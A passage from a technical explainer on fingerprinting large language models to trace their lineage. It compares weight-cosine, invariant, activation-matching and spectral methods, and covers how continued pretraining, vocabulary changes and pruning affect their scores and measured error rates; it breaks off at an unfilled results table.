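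Searching for the best pairing can raise the scores of unrelated models, but AWM largely avoids this because it finds the pairing using the embeddings and computes the score from other matrices. AWM would miss a model that had inherited only feed-forward layers, because it doesn't compare those layers. The tests also covered only changes that the RMSNorm argument allows, so they don't show how AWM would score models under the wider class of changes that Zhu and colleagues describe.

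### Matching hidden activations

Zhu and colleagues also built a test that withstands this wider class. It compares the numbers the feed-forward layers compute while the models process text. A hidden unit should still respond to the same words in the same way after any rearrangement of the embedding dimensions that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

Shuffling the units defeats the exact test described earlier, which relies on their positions. The new test pairs the two models' units twice and checks whether the two pairings agree:

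1. Run both models on the same text and record each hidden unit's gate and up values at every token.
2. Pair A's units with B's by the similarity of their gate values.
3. Pair them again by the similarity of their up values.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two pairings and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, as in the exact test.
5. Combine the layers' results with Fisher's method.

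Suppose B is a shuffled copy of A, so that A's units 1, 2 and 3 are in positions 3, 1 and 2. Pairing the units by gate values and pairing them by up values both give 3, 1, 2, because the shuffle had to move both sets of values together. If B is unrelated to A, there is no reason to expect the two pairings to agree.

The result behaved like a p-value in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, though they have no proof that it is one. For 141 independent pairs of models with the LLaMA-7B architecture, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. For every related pair, including the three transformed models that ICS failed to recognise, the result was too small for the computer's ordinary number format. Four checkpoints of the two separately trained OLMo models gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last is below the usual 5% threshold for significance, but one such value among four isn't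 surprising.

#### Retrained layers

Zhu and colleagues simulated a developer determined to hide a model's origin by replacing the feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a descendant of LLaMA-2-7B, one at a time. They trained each new layer from random weights to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. The test still linked every retrained layer to LLaMA-2-7B. The weakest result, a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, came from layer 31, where the new layer did not reproduce the old one's outputs well.

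This robustness is impressive, but the new layers contained no copied weights, so a low result can mean either that a layer's weights were inherited or that the layer was imitated. The distinction hardly matters in this experiment, because training the replacements required access to the original layers.

The same idea extends the test to models without gates, such as GPT-2. For each pair of models, Zhu and colleagues trained a small gated network to imitate a feed-forward layer of each model, then compared the two gated networks. The test gave 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned descendant, and values from 0.36 to 0.77 for three unrelated pairs.

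#### Tracing Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1

The test can also compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the layers have different widths. Meta had said that it made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues used the test to find out which layers Meta had kept.

For the 3B model, they compared all 32 layers of the original with all 28 layers of the smaller model and counted any result below 0.0001 as a match. If the results behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches. All 28 layers matched layers of the original, in the same order, and only the original's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match. Meta therefore seems to have removed every sixth layer, starting with layer 11.

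In the first layer, the pairing also showed which of the 8B model's 14,336 hidden units Meta had kept in the 3B model, which has 8,192 per layer. The matching units were spread across the whole range, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192.

For the 1B model, 13 of the 16 layers matched. Layers 6 to 11 matched the original's layers 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the last two matched layers 31 and 32. If the pattern of every third layer continued, the three unmatched layers came from layers 24, 27 and 30, but the test didn't confirm this.

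Results for other pruned models were similar. All 32 layers of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B matched the corresponding layers of LLaMA-2-7B. In the 1.3B version, 23 of the 24 layers matched layers of LLaMA-2-7B, though not always those with the same number. The layers of a 16-layer model that Nvidia pruned from Llama 3.1-8B matched the original's first 15 layers and its last layer.

### Spectral fingerprints

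Another approach compares matrices only by properties that rotations can't change. Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The amounts of stretch are the matrix's singular values, and the list of them is its spectrum. Reordering rows or columns, flipping their signs or rotating them changes only the rotations, so the spectrum stays the same.

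The paired attention changes can stretch Wq as well as rotate it, and stretching changes its singular values. GhostSpec, a 2025 method, therefore uses the singular values of products of attention matrices such as WqWkᵀ, in which C cancels. It doesn't have to align the two models' dimensions or run them on any text.

Spectra can also be very stable in training, as in the long reinforcement learning run described earlier.

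However, a spectral fingerprint discards the singular vectors, which hold most of the evidence of descent. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. Two matrices that stretch different inputs by the same amounts have identical spectra.

Independent models may also have similar spectra before training. The singular values of large random matrices follow almost the same curve whatever the seed, so two untrained models with the same architecture and initialization settings would have nearly identical fingerprints. PCS, by contrast, moves towards zero when the seeds differ. A spectral test can separate independent models only by how training changed their spectra, and similar training recipes may change them in similar ways.

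Sorting two lists before comparing them raises their similarity, because lists that fall from high to low tend to look alike. For a large random square matrix, the cosine between its sorted singular values and a straight line falling to zero is about 0.998. The ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first, is still 0.996. A score of 0.99 between two models' sorted singular values therefore means little unless the investigator knows what unrelated models score on the same measure.

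### Standard deviations and the Pangu dispute

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reduces each attention matrix to the standard deviation of its entries. For each type of matrix, these values form a curve across the layers, and the method correlates one model's curves with another's. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the fingerprint is four lists of 48 numbers.

If a matrix's entries average zero, the square of their standard deviation equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of entries. A fingerprint based on the standard deviation therefore survives reordering, sign flips and rotations, but it discards the distribution of the singular values and the directions of the singular vectors.

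In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI published this method and reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. On this basis, it accused Huawei of converting the Qwen model into a mixture of experts and training it further, instead of training its own from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, and said its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

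Whether a correlation of 0.927 is suspicious depends on how similar the curves of unrelated models are. Suppose each curve is the sum of a trend common to both models and some variation of its own. If the two curves vary equally, their correlation is the trend's share of the variance, so 0.927 requires a common trend that explains about 93% of it. Inherited weights could produce such a trend, but so could similar training recipes, if they make the weights grow or shrink with depth in the same way. The 48 layers also provide fewer than 48 independent pieces of evidence, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values.

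Zeng, Chen and colleagues object that statistics of this kind may produce false positives. In their own comparison, the method detected 75% of real descendants at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. The correlation was a reason to investigate Pangu Pro MoE, but it could not establish where the model's weights came from. Because Huawei had released the weights, investigators could also run a much stronger test of the accusation by comparing the attention matrices with a method that keeps their directions.

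## Continued pretraining

Long training can change the direction of the parameter vector even when nobody rearranges the weights. In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues call the effect of continued pretraining negligible, but Zhang and colleagues report PCS scores near zero for several models that had continued pretraining. Neither result isolates the effect of long training.

### How fast pretraining turns the weights

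Zeng and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-NeoX model for 360,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 50,000 steps and compared each one with the next. The last two columns are calculated from their cosines, and the displacements are calculated on the assumption that the change is perpendicular.

| Steps | Cosine | Angle | Implied displacement |
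|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 60,000 | 0.5623 | 56° | 1.47 |
| 60,000 to 110,000 | 0.8465 | 32° | 0.63 |
| 110,000 to 160,000 | 0.8895 | 27° | 0.51 |
| 160,000 to 210,000 | 0.9096 | 25° | 0.46 |
| 210,000 to 260,000 | 0.9213 | 23° | 0.42 |
| 260,000 to 310,000 | 0.9322 | 21° | 0.39 |
| 310,000 to 360,000 | 0.9425 | 20° | 0.35 |

Each stretch of pretraining turned the weight vector less than the one before, but even the last turned it by about 20 degrees. Alpaca's fine-tuning turned LLaMA-7B's by only 2.4 degrees. The result also holds for the larger Olmo-3-7B, where the two late stretches of pretraining had displacements of 0.37 and 0.38.

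The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, but multiplying their cosines gives a rough estimate for longer stretches. This assumes that each stretch changes the weights in a direction at right angles to all the earlier checkpoints. The estimate is 0.9213 × 0.9322 × 0.9425 = 0.81 from step 210,000 to the end, and 0.31 from step 10,000 to the end. The true cosines would be lower if successive changes pointed partly the same way, and higher if they partly cancelled.

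### Learning rate, weight decay and token count

Zeng and colleagues don't state the learning rate of this run, but ordinary settings would explain why 0.94 is lower than most fine-tuning scores. If the rate in the last stretch was 0.00003, a tenth of a common peak for models of this size, and each step moved a weight up or down by that amount at random, 50,000 steps would typically move it by √50,000 (about 224) times the rate, or 0.0067. That is 0.34 of an assumed weight size of 0.02, close to the measured displacement of 0.35. The same estimate gave only 0.006 of the weight size for Shiromani's fine-tuning run, which had far fewer steps and a lower learning rate.

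Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, which by itself would make late checkpoints more alike. Zeng and colleagues take the rising cosines as a sign that the direction of the weights becomes stable, and they expect larger models with longer training to be more stable still. The direction may be stable while the rate stays low, but developers often raise the rate again in continued pretraining so that the model can learn the new material. By the random-step estimate, a rate ten times higher moves the weights as far in 500 steps as the old rate did in 50,000. The stability of a base model's last checkpoints therefore does not guarantee that models trained further from it will stay close to it.

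Weight decay adds to the turn. At each step, the training algorithm multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, commonly 0.1. After N steps, the original weights have shrunk to a fraction s of their size, where s is about e^(−ηλN). Shrinking alone doesn't turn the vector, but it leaves less of the original for the new changes to compete with. If those changes end up with a length of r times the original vector and lie at right angles to it, then

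PCS = s / √(s² + r²).

At a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay shrinks the original weights to 0.8 of their size in about 22,000 steps. With r = 0.5, the cosine is then 0.85, compared with 0.89 without decay.

The token count matters mainly because it determines the number of steps, which is the token count divided by the number of tokens in a batch. Two developers can train on the same 100 billion tokens and move the weights by quite different amounts if one uses larger batches or a lower learning rate.

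The kind of text matters too. Li and colleagues argue that existing methods can fail to detect descent when the data shifts as much as it does from web text to code. In the *SeedPrints* experiment described earlier, the descendant trained on code had a PCS of only 0.585.

### What HuRef's two Chinese models show

Zeng and colleagues support their claim about continued pretraining with Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, whose PCS scores with LLaMA-7B are 0.9968 and 0.9952. These scores imply displacements of 0.080 and 0.098. Chinese-LLaMA therefore moved only slightly further than MiniGPT-4, which had a displacement of 0.078 without continued pretraining.

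The way these models were made limits what the scores can show. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, explain that they used LoRA for all their models, in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They trained only the embedding and output matrices in full. For the basic seven-billion-parameter Chinese-LLaMA, they worked in two stages:

1. They froze the transformer layers and trained the embeddings, so that the new Chinese tokens could settle in without disturbing the rest of the model.
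2. They added LoRA corrections of rank 8 to the four attention matrices in each layer and trained these together with the embedding and output matrices.

The feed-forward matrices, which hold about 64% of LLaMA-7B's weights, didn't change. Cui and colleagues report that 6.06% of the model's weights were trainable in the second stage. Almost all of these belong to the embedding and output matrices, because the LoRA corrections contain only about 8.4 million numbers, or 0.12% of the model's total.

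The training was also short. The basic model was trained on 20 gigabytes of text, or about four billion tokens, assuming three bytes per Chinese character and the 16 tokens per 28 characters that Cui and colleagues get for a sample sentence. A "Plus" version was trained on 120 gigabytes, or roughly 23 billion tokens, and had LoRA corrections in the feed-forward matrices as well. Zeng and colleagues don't specify which version they scored. Chinese-Alpaca is no better as evidence, because it is Chinese-LLaMA after further LoRA training on instructions.

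These two models therefore can't show what happens when a developer trains every weight on hundreds of billions of tokens.

The ICS scores of Chinese-LLaMA (0.9357) and Chinese-Alpaca (0.9135) suggest that their embeddings changed more than their PCS shows. The other eight LLaMA-7B descendants with a published PCS all had an ICS of at least 0.992. The original rows of the embedding and output matrices hold only 3.9% of the base's weights, so if they accounted for all of Chinese-LLaMA's displacement of 0.080, they would have moved by about 0.4 of their own length. ICS is more sensitive to such a change because the embeddings enter each product twice. BiLLa, another LLaMA-7B descendant with continued pretraining in a new language, had an ICS of 0.8256, but Zeng and colleagues give no PCS for it.

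### Why REEF's scores fall to zero

Zhang and colleagues compared six descendants with LLaMA-2-7B and listed the amount of further training for each.

| Model | Further training, in tokens | PCS | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9979 | 0.9952 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9949 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9994 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.4996 |
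| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.2550 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.2257 |

Parameter cosine similarity (PCS) reportedly becomes ineffective by the 1.8 billion tokens used to fine-tune WizardMath. If so, the test would be useless for continued pretraining and unreliable even for some instruction tuning.

Training volume can't plausibly explain these numbers. Vicuna's PCS of 0.9985 implies a displacement of about 0.055, while WizardMath's PCS of 0.0250 implies one of about 40. WizardMath would have had to move more than 700 times as far as Vicuna on about five times as many tokens. Llemma had almost 400 times as much training as WizardMath, yet its PCS is nearly the same.

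WizardMath's other scores are also inconsistent with this explanation. Its ICS is higher than those of Vicuna and the finance model. ICS covers only the last two layers, so it could miss large changes elsewhere, but AWM compares the query and key matrices in every layer. Zeng, Chen and colleagues measured an AWM score of 0.9999 for WizardMath, the highest among the eight LLaMA-2-7B descendants they list, so its weights apparently changed very little.

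An offset in the parameter vector would explain the low score better. As shown earlier, adding a single token to the vocabulary shifts the position of nearly every later weight, so even an exact copy has a cosine of about 0.02. WizardMath's 0.0250 is close to that. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that Chinese-LLaMA-2's larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed to encode Chinese Wikipedia by 43.9%.

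The offset is inferred for WizardMath, CodeLlama and Llemma. It could arise without a new language, because developers often add a padding token, which fills short examples up to a common length. Cui and colleagues added one to Chinese-Alpaca, whose vocabulary has 49,954 tokens, one more than Chinese-LLaMA's. If this explanation is right, the three models' configuration files should list more than LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, and those of Vicuna and the finance model should list exactly 32,000. Matching the matrices by name and recomputing the scores would settle the question, and should bring WizardMath's score close to 1.

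The offset could also explain why the four low scores fall as training increases. In a shifted comparison, the original embedding rows are the only large block that still lines up with the base's. If WizardMath's embeddings stayed almost the same, they contribute about 0.025 to its score, and the other models' lower scores would mean that their embeddings changed direction. By this rough estimate, the cosine between a model's embeddings and the base's is about 0.5 for Chinese-LLaMA-2 and 0.4 for CodeLlama and Llemma.

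Other results for CodeLlama don't fit a collapse either. Tong and colleagues measured a PCS of 0.686 between CodeLlama-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 0.0105. Wizwand's *Model Fingerprinting Robustness on CodeLLaMA 7B*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 0.5301 in an entry from April 2026 but doesn't explain the calculation. Two fixed sets of weights have only one cosine once their entries are matched, so the researchers must have matched the entries differently or used different files. The higher scores suggest that 500 billion tokens turned the vector a long way, but well short of a right angle.

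### ICS falls faster than PCS

The offset can't explain the decline in ICS, because ICS doesn't depend on the order in which a program joins the matrices. A mismatch between two models' lists of rare tokens could lower ICS, especially for Chinese-LLaMA-2, which has many new tokens. ICS should also be more sensitive to training than PCS.

Each invariant term is a product of four matrices. If training leaves each matrix with a cosine of c to its original, and the changes are random and independent, the cosine between the products is about c⁴. The ICS is therefore about 0.66 when c is 0.9 and about 0.24 when c is 0.7.

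CodeLlama's ICS of 0.2550 corresponds to c = 0.71, close to the PCS of 0.686 that Tong and colleagues found. Llemma's 0.2257 corresponds to c = 0.69. Llemma's developers started from CodeLlama, so its 700 billion tokens include CodeLlama's 500 billion, and a small difference between the two models is expected. Real weights aren't random, and ICS uses only two layers and 4,096 tokens, so the agreement between ICS and PCS may be partly coincidence. Still, that agreement is hard to reconcile with a true PCS of 0.01.

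Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested ICS and AWM on ten descendants that were trained on at least 500 billion further tokens. They report how many standard deviations each pair's similarity is from the average for unrelated pairs. The table gives seven of these results as approximate similarities, calculated from that average and the value for nearly unchanged models. The published distances don't show whether a pair is above or below the average, so where ICS is very low, the conversion gives only an upper limit.

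| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Approximate ICS | Approximate AWM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 500 billion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| CodeGemma-2B | 500 billion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 520 billion | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 700 billion | at most 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 trillion | at most 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion | at most 0.04 | 0.38 |

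ICS barely separates the two specialized Qwen2.5 models from unrelated models. Qwen2.5-Math is only 0.28 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, and Qwen2.5-Coder is 0.57, while a typical fine-tuned model is about 44 away. AWM still identifies both Qwen2.5 models easily, because its highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.015.

The first three rows show that the number of tokens in continued pretraining doesn't determine the similarity by itself. CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-7B had nearly the same amount of further training, mainly on code, but one kept an ICS of about 0.89 and the other fell to 0.23. The models differ in architecture, and probably in learning rate and batch size, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

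### Comparing matrix by matrix

Comparing each matrix with its counterpart avoids the offset, so it gives better evidence about long training. Wang found average cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 for four Qwen2.5 coding and mathematics models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which implies that training changed the weights by 0.9 to 1.6 times their original length.

According to Wang, a model's weights stay closely aligned with its base's after ordinary post-training, but not after continued pretraining on a large enough scale. Even when the weights are no longer closely aligned, they can still be clearly recognisable as derived from the base. These averages are not exactly PCS scores, so the PCS of the whole models could be somewhat higher or lower.

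According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Coder models continued training from their bases on 5.2 trillion tokens of individual code files and then about 300 billion tokens of whole code repositories. This total is almost eight times what Llemma had and more than twice LLaMA-2's entire pretraining.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses a comparison that needs less compute. The program gives each matrix a standard name based on its layer and role, such as "attention query". It then reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from fixed positions in each matrix, so any two models with matching shapes are sampled in the same places. The cosine excludes the embeddings, so adding a token doesn't shift the sampled positions. With about 524,000 sampled weights per matrix, random sampling error would be around 0.001.

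The program picked the correct base from eight candidates for both CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. But it combines the cosine with three other measures, one of which compares singular values, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't report the cosines for these two models. The result therefore shows that evidence of descent survived continued pretraining, but not how much of that evidence was in the cosine.

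Continued pretraining seems to change singular values much less than directions. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a spectral similarity of 0.9727 between Qwen2.5-7B and its Coder model, and 0.9862 for its Math model. The most similar unrelated pair scored 0.2288. These figures aren't comparable with Wang's cosines, which depend on direction.

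### How many tokens make the test fail

These studies don't establish a token count at which a correctly aligned PCS stops working. The lowest average in Wang's comparison, 0.53, is far above the scores of unrelated models of this size. Bin Adil and Aamir, for example, measured 0.003 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and an unrelated model of the same shape. Zeng, Chen and colleagues described no adjustment for changed vocabularies, but the PCS they computed still identified six of their ten heavily trained descendants at a 1% false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues detected Llemma with their permutation test after what they count as 750 billion tokens of further training.

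The cut-off has to be low enough to detect continued pretraining. A cut-off of 0.99 or even 0.8 would miss all four of Wang's continued-pretraining models. A cut-off of 0.1 would find them, provided unrelated models with the same architecture score well below that.

The further training needed to lower the cosine from 0.53 to 0.1 depends on weight decay. Without decay, each change makes the vector longer, so later changes of the same size alter its direction less. If the displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps, the developer would need about 39 times as many steps to reach 0.1 as to reach 0.53. With enough decay to keep the vector's length constant, each further run of the same length multiplies the cosine by 0.53, so fewer than four times as many steps would be enough. Both estimates assume that the changes continue in new directions and that the average learning rate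 stays the same. A developer who raises the learning rate could reach 0.1 with fewer tokens, but would be more likely to damage what the model had already learned.

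## Measured error rates on known pairs

A cut-off such as 0.1 is safe if few descendants score below it and few unrelated models score above it. Researchers estimate both error rates by scoring pairs of models whose ancestry they know.

### Counting the errors

A false match is also called a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs whose score reaches the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of real descendants whose score reaches it.

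Suppose two methods each score four related and five unrelated pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Method | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.97, 0.60, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.00 |
| B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a method's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. Under either method, the related pair scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible comparisons, so both have an AUC of 0.80. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

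The true positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of descendants a method finds when its threshold lets through at most one unrelated pair in a hundred. With five unrelated pairs, the threshold has to be above all five of their scores. Method A finds three of its four descendants at that threshold. Method B finds none, because its highest score belongs to an unrelated pair.

The false positive rate matters most when a score may support an accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed descendant. Unrelated models may also greatly outnumber copies. If 10 of 1,000 suspect models are copies, a 10% false positive rate would wrongly flag 99 models, while a 1% rate would flag about 10. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of candidate bases tested. With the 37 bases in modelDNA's database and a 1% error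 rate for each, the chance of at least one false match would be about 31% if the errors were independent.

### The 150-pair comparison

The largest comparison across kinds of modification is in the AWM paper, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They collected 60 pairs of a base model and its descendant, ten for each of six kinds of modification. For the unrelated pairs, they took ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion, and compared each model with the others of its size, which gives 45 pairs per size, or 90 in all. One false positive among 90 is 1.1%, so keeping the false positive rate within the 1% limit requires a threshold above the similarity of every unrelated pair.

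The table gives their results for PCS. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Modification | AUC | True positive rate at 1% | Estimated average PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.958 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.959 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.984 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Added vision or audio | 0.802 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Conversion to mixture of experts | 0.791 | 0.00 | below 0.01 |
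| Pruning | 0.666 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| All 60 pairs | 0.860 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

PCS found 26 of the 60 descendants. The other methods found more, except REEF, which compares models' internal activations instead of their weights.

| Method | AUC | True positive rate at 1% | Descendants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 60 |
| ICS | 0.957 | 0.867 | 52 |
| Standard deviations of attention matrices | 0.957 | 0.750 | 45 |
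| PCS | 0.860 | 0.433 | 26 |
| REEF | 0.778 | 0.300 | 18 |

ICS and the standard-deviation method have the same AUC, but ICS found seven more descendants at the strict threshold. Of the eight that ICS missed, five had gone through continued pretraining, two were pruned and one was a mixture of experts.

### Why PCS missed half the fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models should be easy to match to their base model, since fine-tuning usually leaves a cosine above 0.98. AWM gave all ten of these models a similarity of at least 0.96, so their weights had not changed unusually much. The low PCS scores therefore probably come from how the program lined up the weights.

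Zeng, Chen and colleagues don't publish PCS scores for individual pairs, but they do report each group's average distance from the mean unrelated score. This distance is 163 standard deviations of the unrelated scores for reinforcement learning and 74 for fine-tuning. If the nine detected reinforcement learning models scored nearly 1 and the missed one nearly 0, their average PCS would be about 0.9. Scaling the other groups' averages in proportion gives 0.41 for fine-tuning, which would fit four models near 1 and six near 0.

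Comparing each of the ten related pairs with each of the 90 unrelated pairs gives 900 comparisons, and an AUC of 0.958 means that the related pair scored lower in about 38 of them. The five missed pairs must account for all 38, so on average each scored below only seven or eight unrelated pairs. An added token would produce such scores, low but above most unrelated ones, because it lowers the score to about 0.02.

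The paper gives neither vocabulary sizes nor individual scores, so readers cannot confirm that the missed models are the ones with changed vocabularies. One likely case is WizardMath, which is in the fine-tuning group and scored only 0.025 in REEF's comparison.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) and *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) later recomputed PCS after matching the corresponding matrices. The table shows the new scores against LLaMA-2-7B for the four models that scored 0.025 or lower in REEF's comparison.

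| Descendant | PCS, Tang | PCS, Zhang and Xu | ICS, Tang | ICS, Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 0.9996 | 0.9965 | 0.9993 | 0.9985 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 0.9276 | 0.9390 | 0.4626 | 0.7309 |
| CodeLlama | 0.5333 | 0.5301 | 0.0175 | 0.5112 |
| Llemma | 0.5081 | 0.5052 | 0.0159 | 0.5104 |

WizardMath's score rises from 0.025 to nearly 1, so its low score came from misalignment, not training. Misalignment also explains most of the drop for Chinese-LLaMA-2. CodeLlama and Llemma did change a great deal, but their scores are still far above those of unrelated models.

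The two teams' PCS scores agree to within about 0.01, but their ICS scores for CodeLlama differ by almost 0.5. Computing ICS involves more choices than computing PCS, such as which rare tokens to use and whether to standardise the rows, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues do. An investigator who reports an ICS score should therefore publish the code used to compute it.

### Continued pretraining and changed shapes

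Alignment also explains why PCS did no worse on continued pretraining than on fine-tuning. Misalignment lowers the cosine to almost zero, but long training lowers it only to perhaps 0.5, which still passes a threshold set just above the scores of unrelated pairs. The six detected models in the continued pretraining group had an average PCS of about 0.7, by the same estimate as before.

PCS found one more of these ten models than ICS did and had a higher AUC (0.959 against 0.879). A difference of one model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that ICS falls faster under long training. Two of the models ICS missed were the 70-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama and CodeLlama-Python. Their ICS scores were about three standard deviations from the average unrelated pair, while their AWM scores were more than 230 standard deviations away.

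In the groups with changed shapes, the scores depend mostly on the program. AWM gave all ten vision and audio models a similarity above 0.8, so their language models were still close to the base. However, their average PCS was only about 0.08.

The average of 0.09 for pruned models is consistent with one model scoring near 0.9 and nine scoring near 0. The model near 0.9 may be Nvidia's Minitron-Depth, which kept the full width of its layers. It also kept the first 15 layers in their original order, as Zhu and colleagues found for a 16-layer Nvidia model. A program that cut the longer vector to the length of the shorter one would still have compared most of those weights correctly.

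Matching the matrices isn't enough when pruning has removed rows and columns from them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fill in the missing entries with zeros if they know which ones the developer removed, and otherwise cut both matrices to their common size. They measured a cosine similarity of 0.0000 for all six Sheared-LLaMA models. Tang and colleagues measured 0.022 to 0.030, below the average of 0.034 for unrelated models in their main test. No threshold could detect these models without also flagging unrelated ones, unless the tester first worked out which rows and columns survived.

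### How far the percentages can be trusted

Ten pairs per group is a small sample. Detecting five of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true detection rate. The pairs are also not very varied. Half of the 60 descend from LLaMA-2 models, and the mixture-of-experts group includes three models and fine-tuned versions of the same three.

The false positive rate is just as uncertain. Even with a threshold above all 90 unrelated scores, the rate could be as high as 3.3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 independent unrelated pairs with no false positives. The 90 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 20 models and each model appears in nine pairs.

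They also cover only two sizes, although the descendants range from about one billion to 70 billion parameters. This matters for PCS because small unrelated models can score as high as 0.3. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't use a threshold set on other models.

AWM's developers built the benchmark on which AWM got a perfect result. They published the list of models. Some of the developers had also worked on PCS and ICS, so they had no obvious reason to make those methods look bad, but they still chose the pairs and the implementations.

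The perfect result includes one fairly close case. Llama-3.2-1B scored only 12 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, while most fine-tuned models scored about 355 above it. Its score corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the highest similarity for an unrelated pair was 0.015.

### Three evaluations by other teams

#### ATTNDIFF

ATTNDIFF changes one word in a prompt so that the new prompt conflicts in meaning with the original, and measures how the model's attention shifts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested how well it and several older methods separate 36 descendants of LLaMA-2-7B from 33 models they class as unrelated. The AUC was 0.988 for ATTNDIFF, 0.987 for REEF, 0.979 for ICS and 0.957 for PCS.

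At a threshold of 0.9, PCS flagged 29 of the 36 descendants and 4 of the 33 unrelated models, giving a true positive rate of 0.806 and a precision (the share of flagged models that are real descendants) of 0.879. At a threshold of 0.1, it flagged 16 of the unrelated models. The PCS result is hard to accept as it stands, because nothing else in the literature on large models suggests that an unrelated model would have a cosine above 0.9.

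Some of the 33 may have been descendants. Zhang, Xu and colleagues drew the unrelated group partly from tables that score models against their own bases, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct against Qwen2.5-14B. If a few of those scores ended up in the unrelated group, correct PCS matches would be counted as false positives.

The individual scores are more useful, and they include models trained by reinforcement learning, for which HuRef gave no PCS. Four descendants of LLaMA-2-7B trained with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) or DPO scored between 0.9935 and 1.0000.

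#### LineageBench

Bin Adil and Aamir built LineageBench to test modelDNA. They chose 15 public models whose parentage the publishing organisations had documented, rather than rely on the Hugging Face metadata field that the tool is supposed to check. Thirteen of these models count towards the score. The benchmark also has 107 unrelated pairs, made by pairing each of the thirteen with bases from other families and the bases with each other.

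modelDNA converts its four measures into a probability. If it can't compute one of the measures, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs, so a missing measurement doesn't count as evidence of descent. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive.

The method ranked the true base first for all thirteen models, with an AUC of 1.0 and no false positives. The lowest probability for a true pair was 0.943, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, which had also moved furthest from its base in Wang's comparison. The highest probability for an unrelated pair was 0.660. That pair falls in the inconclusive range by Bin Adil and Aamir's own limits, although they say no pair did.

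The modelDNA benchmark reports "no errors at this scale", which is a fair description because the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.8% even if the 107 pairs were independent. The score excludes two difficult descendants: a 4-bit copy and SOLAR, which has extra layers and for which modelDNA found no match. The benchmark tests the four measures together, so it gives no error rate for PCS alone.

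#### TrFP

Tang and colleagues provide the best recent test of PCS. They took seven model families with eight models each, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions, and used the base and instruct models of each family as possible sources. They left seven quantized models out of the PCS test because they couldn't compare the packed weights directly, which left 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every method.

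| Method | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged | Average score, unrelated | Average score, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
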